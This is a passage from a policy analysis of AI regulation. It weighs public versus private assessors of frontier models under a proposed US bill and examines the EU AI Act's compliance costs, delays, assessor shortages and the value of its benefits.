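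Splitting such a small market among several IVOs also duplicates work. Three IVOs would each need secure computers, biologists and security experts, perhaps to serve only one or two developers. A single public institute could use the same staff to review all the developers and compare their safeguards directly. It could also act on classified warnings without first finding a private employee with the right clearance.

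But a public institute also faces political pressure. Ministers may want a domestic company to beat a foreign rival, or may want to punish a company that has criticised them. The government may also be buying the model for its own agencies. An institute with no competitor can become attached to one method of testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites varied perspectives and expertise as an advantage of outside assessment, and a single office would lose some of that variety.

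interface, a European think tank, recommends doing both. It wants the EU's AI Office and member states to support private assessors with competitions and grants, and to explore expanding governments' own capacity for evaluation.

For frontier models, the best arrangement is probably a public institute that chooses private teams to test the models, pays them from a levy on developers, and repeats some of the tests itself. Developers could no longer choose their assessor, and the government would have to explain publicly why it disagreed with an outside team. The institute should have a fixed budget and a director whom ministers can't dismiss over an unwelcome finding. For the CV sorter, a cheaper version with registered private auditors and random repeat checks would be enough.

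### Who supervises the IVOs

The FRONTIER Act depends heavily on its Under Secretary, who would have to write the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, the rules for licensing IVOs, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant, all within 180 days of enactment. The office would also set up channels for incident reports, review the reports, and advise the Secretary of Commerce on emergency orders.

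The bill creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, which says that the Secretary makes the appointment. The Senate would have no vote, although it normally confirms the department's other under secretaries. The bill doesn't set up an organisation, authorise a budget or grant special power to pay technical experts more than ordinary officials. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

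Critics are right that this is more than a drafting problem. The office needs staff who can tell a good test for biological weapons from a bad one. Otherwise, its licensing decisions will rest on the applicants' own descriptions of their methods. The office would have to compete with industry for such people, as CAISI does. Even the less demanding California scheme needs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the auditor registry.

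The Under Secretary would also have a personal reason to defend a bad licence, because correcting the mistake would mean reversing their own finding that the IVO's plan was adequate to keep models acceptably safe. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. These reports could reveal a weak market, but the bill's instructions for them don't include evaluating the Under Secretary's work.

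Congress could fix much of this without changing the rest of the bill. It could put the office in CAISI, which already has people who test models, or fund a new office properly and let it hire outside the normal pay scale. Senate confirmation and a fixed term would make the Under Secretary harder to pressure. Licence fees could pay for some of the supervision, but the office shouldn't depend on them entirely, because it would then lose income each time it revoked a licence.

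## Costs, delay and the shortage of assessors

Companies will bear most of the cost of the AI Act's assessments, in staff time and fees to outside assessors. Estimates for a single high-risk system range from about €6,000 to more than €300,000, mainly because they include different costs.

### What one system costs

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. It put the cost of meeting the requirements on data, documentation and information for users at a little over €10,000. Companies would do about a third of that work anyway, so the added cost was €6,000 to €7,000. The Commission excluded €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because a competent company already checks that its product works, and €7,764 for human oversight, because the deployer pays for it.

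The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the total for the five items at €29,277 before any deductions. The think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out the study, which supplied the Commission's numbers. They assumed 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, a wage that most of the experts they consulted thought too low for AI specialists. Doubling it would add at least €11,000.

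| Cost | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One-off, per company: new quality management system | €180,000 to €292,550, including outside audits | 100 employees, no existing system |
| One-off, per company: upgrade of an existing quality management system | €104,750 to €137,300, including outside audits | 100 employees |
| Yearly, per company: maintenance | €71,400 | One full-time employee and an outside audit |
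| Per AI system: meeting the requirements | €6,000 to €7,000, or €29,277 with nothing deducted | Development cost of €170,000 |
| Per AI system: outside examination | €16,800 to €23,000 | The lower figure applies if another law already requires an assessment |
| Yearly, per deployer: human oversight | €5,000 to €8,000 | About a tenth of a full-time job |

The company-wide figures rest largely on interviews with one expert at Philips, who described a firm launching a single medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered these figures the most realistic estimates.

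A provider that uses internal control avoids the outside audits but still needs a quality management system. According to the study, a CV-sorting company with 100 employees and no such system would spend about €125,000 to €225,000 to set one up and document its first program. This includes €30,000 for an information security system, which the researchers expected to become best practice.

Prices for outside assessment are starting to appear. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) is a price list from a certification company that hopes to become a notified body under the Act. BSI charges €4,356 a day, with a three-day minimum, to review the technical documentation, data and model, so the review costs at least €13,068. The Commission had expected reviewing the documentation to cost €3,000 to €7,500. If the audit of the quality management system took five days, the first bill would be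 about €34,000, before a discount of 10% to 20% for smaller companies.

### The dispute over the total

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (Center for Data Innovation, 2021) forecast compliance costs of more than €10 billion a year by 2025. It also forecast a 20% fall in European investment in AI, according to Tech Monitor. CEPS (2021) replied that the critics had taken the study's upper estimate, which covered every AI system, and ignored the work companies would do anyway.

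The study's estimates for 2025 depend heavily on these choices. Applying the requirements to all AI systems would cost the EU up to €11.4 billion. Subtracting the cost of work companies would do anyway reduces this to €7.3 billion, and then counting only the 10% of systems assumed to be high-risk reduces it to €726 million.

CEPS was right that most AI systems are not subject to these duties, but the 10% estimate for the share that are is also a guess. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, disputed it in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* because the Act defined high-risk systems so broadly. He wanted the Parliament to commission a substitute assessment. If the share were 30%, the total cost would be about €2.2 billion.

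The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of quality management. Commission staff told ITIF, which published *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had quality management in place. That is plausible for a manufacturer of medical devices or lifts, but less so for a small software company that has never sold a regulated product, and the critics had the better argument about such companies.

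The newest official figures are in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which acknowledged that there were "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs because most of the Act had yet to apply. It repeated the 2021 estimates and added that, without harmonised standards, costs would rise by an average of 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year in total.

The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. Of those who answered the question, 20% expected an increase of at least 80%, about 13% expected 50% to 80%, and about 27% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Using the middle of each range, and 80% for the top group:

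0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34

The Commission thus seems to have counted everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. The average among only the companies that gave a figure is about 57%. Both numbers are weak evidence because the whole survey had 44 responses.

### Why the EU postponed the rules

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that delays in standards and national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected.

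Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which supervises the market, and a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both, 12 had made partial progress and six had named neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A country without a notifying authority can't designate notified bodies, even if it has enough qualified assessors.

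Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, expects that designations may not start until early 2027, after the EU and member states have adopted the necessary implementing rules. That would leave less than two years for authorities to designate notified bodies and for those bodies to assess devices before the rules for AI in products apply in August 2028. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks towards the deadline and complains that legislators left almost two years largely unused. Its members have a commercial interest in quick designation, but no one disputes that the implementing rules, designation and assessment have to come in that order.

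Businesses had a good case for delay. A provider of biometric systems can't hire a notified body if none exists. Even a provider that is allowed to assess itself might build its procedures around one reading of the law and have to change them when the standards arrive. Niestadt reports that small firms' representatives wanted standards and official guidance to come first.

Consumer groups and other non-profits replied that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The digital rights group EDRi called the European Commission's plans a "sweeping deregulation agenda", according to CIO Dive. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argued that the changes were technical and that the Commission had no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But there was at least one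 real choice, over how to set the start date. The Commission proposed tying it to the availability of standards, while the technology lobby group CCIA wanted fixed dates, which the legislators adopted.

The shortage of assessors justifies a delay much better for biometric systems and regulated products than for the CV sorter, whose provider doesn't need a notified body. For hiring software, the EU could have kept the original date for duties that depend less on standards, such as keeping logs and telling employers about known faults. Companies would save an estimated €68 million to €204 million a year, but that estimate doesn't include the losses of applicants whom a biased program rejects during the extra 16 months.

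### The backlog in medical devices

The EU had a similar problem with its stricter medical device law, which took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace certificates issued under the old rules. When the Commission proposed an extension in January 2023, it reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. The EU then moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

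The extension applied only to manufacturers that had submitted an application by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a notified body by September 2024, so companies couldn't use the extra time to put off applying. The postponement of the AI Act has no such condition. One would have made little sense in 2026, when there were hardly any assessors to apply to, but legislators should consider one if they have to postpone the rules for AI in products again.

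### A hypothetical queue

Suppose ten notified bodies can each complete 20 AI assessments a year, and 500 systems apply on the same day. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published reliable ones. The last system's wait is:

applications ÷ (bodies × assessments per body per year) = 500 ÷ (10 × 20) = 2.5 years

| Change | Applications | Assessments per year | Last system waits | What it gives up |
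|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 200 | 2.5 years | Early access to useful systems |
| Raise the threshold to exclude 200 systems | 300 | 200 | 1.5 years | Any assessment of those 200 |
| Add ten notified bodies | 500 | 400 | 1.25 years | Money and, if expertise is scarce, quality |
| Let 250 providers assess themselves | 250 | 200 | 1.25 years | An independent check on half the systems |

Self-assessment shortens the queue as much as doubling the number of notified bodies would, and it costs the government almost nothing. That helps to explain why the AI Act relies on it heavily. Adding notified bodies preserves the outside check, but it shortens the queue only if they find new experts. If 20 bodies share the assessors of ten, they will still complete about 200 assessments a year.

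Notified bodies could also change the order of assessment, starting with the systems that would do the most harm if they failed, or with those that would do the most good. The last system would still wait two and a half years, but its delay would matter less.

The queue is also harder to clear than the first calculation suggests. If another 250 systems apply each year, it grows by 50 a year. With four-year certificates, 500 certified systems would also need about 125 renewals a year. If a renewal takes as long as a first assessment, assessors would have time for only 75 new systems a year.

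Postponing the rules helps only if assessors are working in the meantime. If designations start in February 2027 and take a year, the ten notified bodies have six months before the August 2028 deadline. They can complete 100 assessments in that time, so the other 400 systems miss the deadline.

For a provider, waiting may cost more than the assessment. A provider whose program would earn €10,000 a month in profit would lose €300,000 over a delay of two and a half years, 13 times the study's highest estimate for an outside examination. The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't estimated the cost of delay. BSI charges €10,925 a day for "dedicated" reviews, which have more predictable scheduling. That is two and a half times its standard rate, and a large company can afford it more easily than a start-up.

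### Who bears the burden

The study's estimates imply a simple formula for a company with up to 100 employees and no quality management system. At the low end, its costs in the first year, with one product and a notified body, are roughly:

€167,000 + €970 × number of employees

| Employees | First-year cost, low estimate | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About €177,000 | €17,700 |
| 50 | About €216,000 | €4,300 |
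| 100 | About €264,000 | €2,600 |

The researchers assumed, rather than measured, that half of most set-up and audit costs are the same for every company. The pattern is still believable, since a firm of ten needs most of the same procedures as a firm of 100. Some companies told the researchers they might avoid regulated products altogether.

The Commission concluded in 2021 that the requirements would not create a barrier to entry for small firms. In the same document, it conceded that support such as free advice and testing facilities would not fully offset these firms' costs, and that some of them might stay out of certain markets. The amended Act's simpler paperwork may help a little. The Commission estimated savings of about €2,000 per high-risk system for companies just above the small and medium-sized category.

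Late entrants face a further disadvantage because the Act exempts designs already on sale. A company that launches its CV sorter in 2028 must complete an assessment that older competitors can skip. In a market that needs notified bodies, the newcomer would also have to wait behind earlier applicants. This gives established companies a commercial reason to accept the rules, even if they had no part in writing them.

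Deployers may pay more than providers. If 100 employers use the CV sorter and each spends €5,000 a year on human oversight, they spend €500,000 a year in total, compared with the provider's €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements. Some employers would have paid recruiters to check the rankings anyway. Still, the Commission's total of €100 million to €500 million for compliance excludes human oversight, which could be the largest cost.

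### What the benefits are worth

The Commission expected the Act to increase trust in AI and therefore its use, give companies legal certainty and reduce discrimination. It didn't estimate the monetary value of these benefits, but it cited a European Parliament study which found that a common EU framework for AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national rules. Most of that gain would presumably come from having one law instead of 27, and a single law without prior assessment might achieve much of it.

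European data protection law offers a partial comparison. The Commission's 2025 document cites an estimate by France's data protection authority that the law had prevented €585 million to €1.4 billion in losses from poor cybersecurity. The estimate covers only a small part of the law's benefits, and the rest remain hard to measure even after years of enforcement.

For the AI Act, a break-even calculation is more useful than another forecast. If p is the share of outside assessments that lead a provider to fix a harmful fault it would otherwise have missed, and H is the average harm such a fault would have done, an assessment that costs €23,000 is worth having when:

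p × H > €23,000

If one assessment in ten finds such a fault, assessment is worth its cost only if the fault would do at least €230,000 of harm. For a CV sorter that ranks 100,000 applicants, that is €2.30 per applicant, and a fair chance at a job is surely worth more than that to those affected. If only one assessment in 1,000 finds a fault, the figure is €230 per applicant, and it is much less clear that assessment is worth its cost.

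Nobody has measured p for AI systems. Costs can be at least partly estimated from price lists and working hours, but when a provider fixes a fault before sale, there are no victims to count. Notified bodies could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing how many systems they sent back for changes and what was wrong with them.
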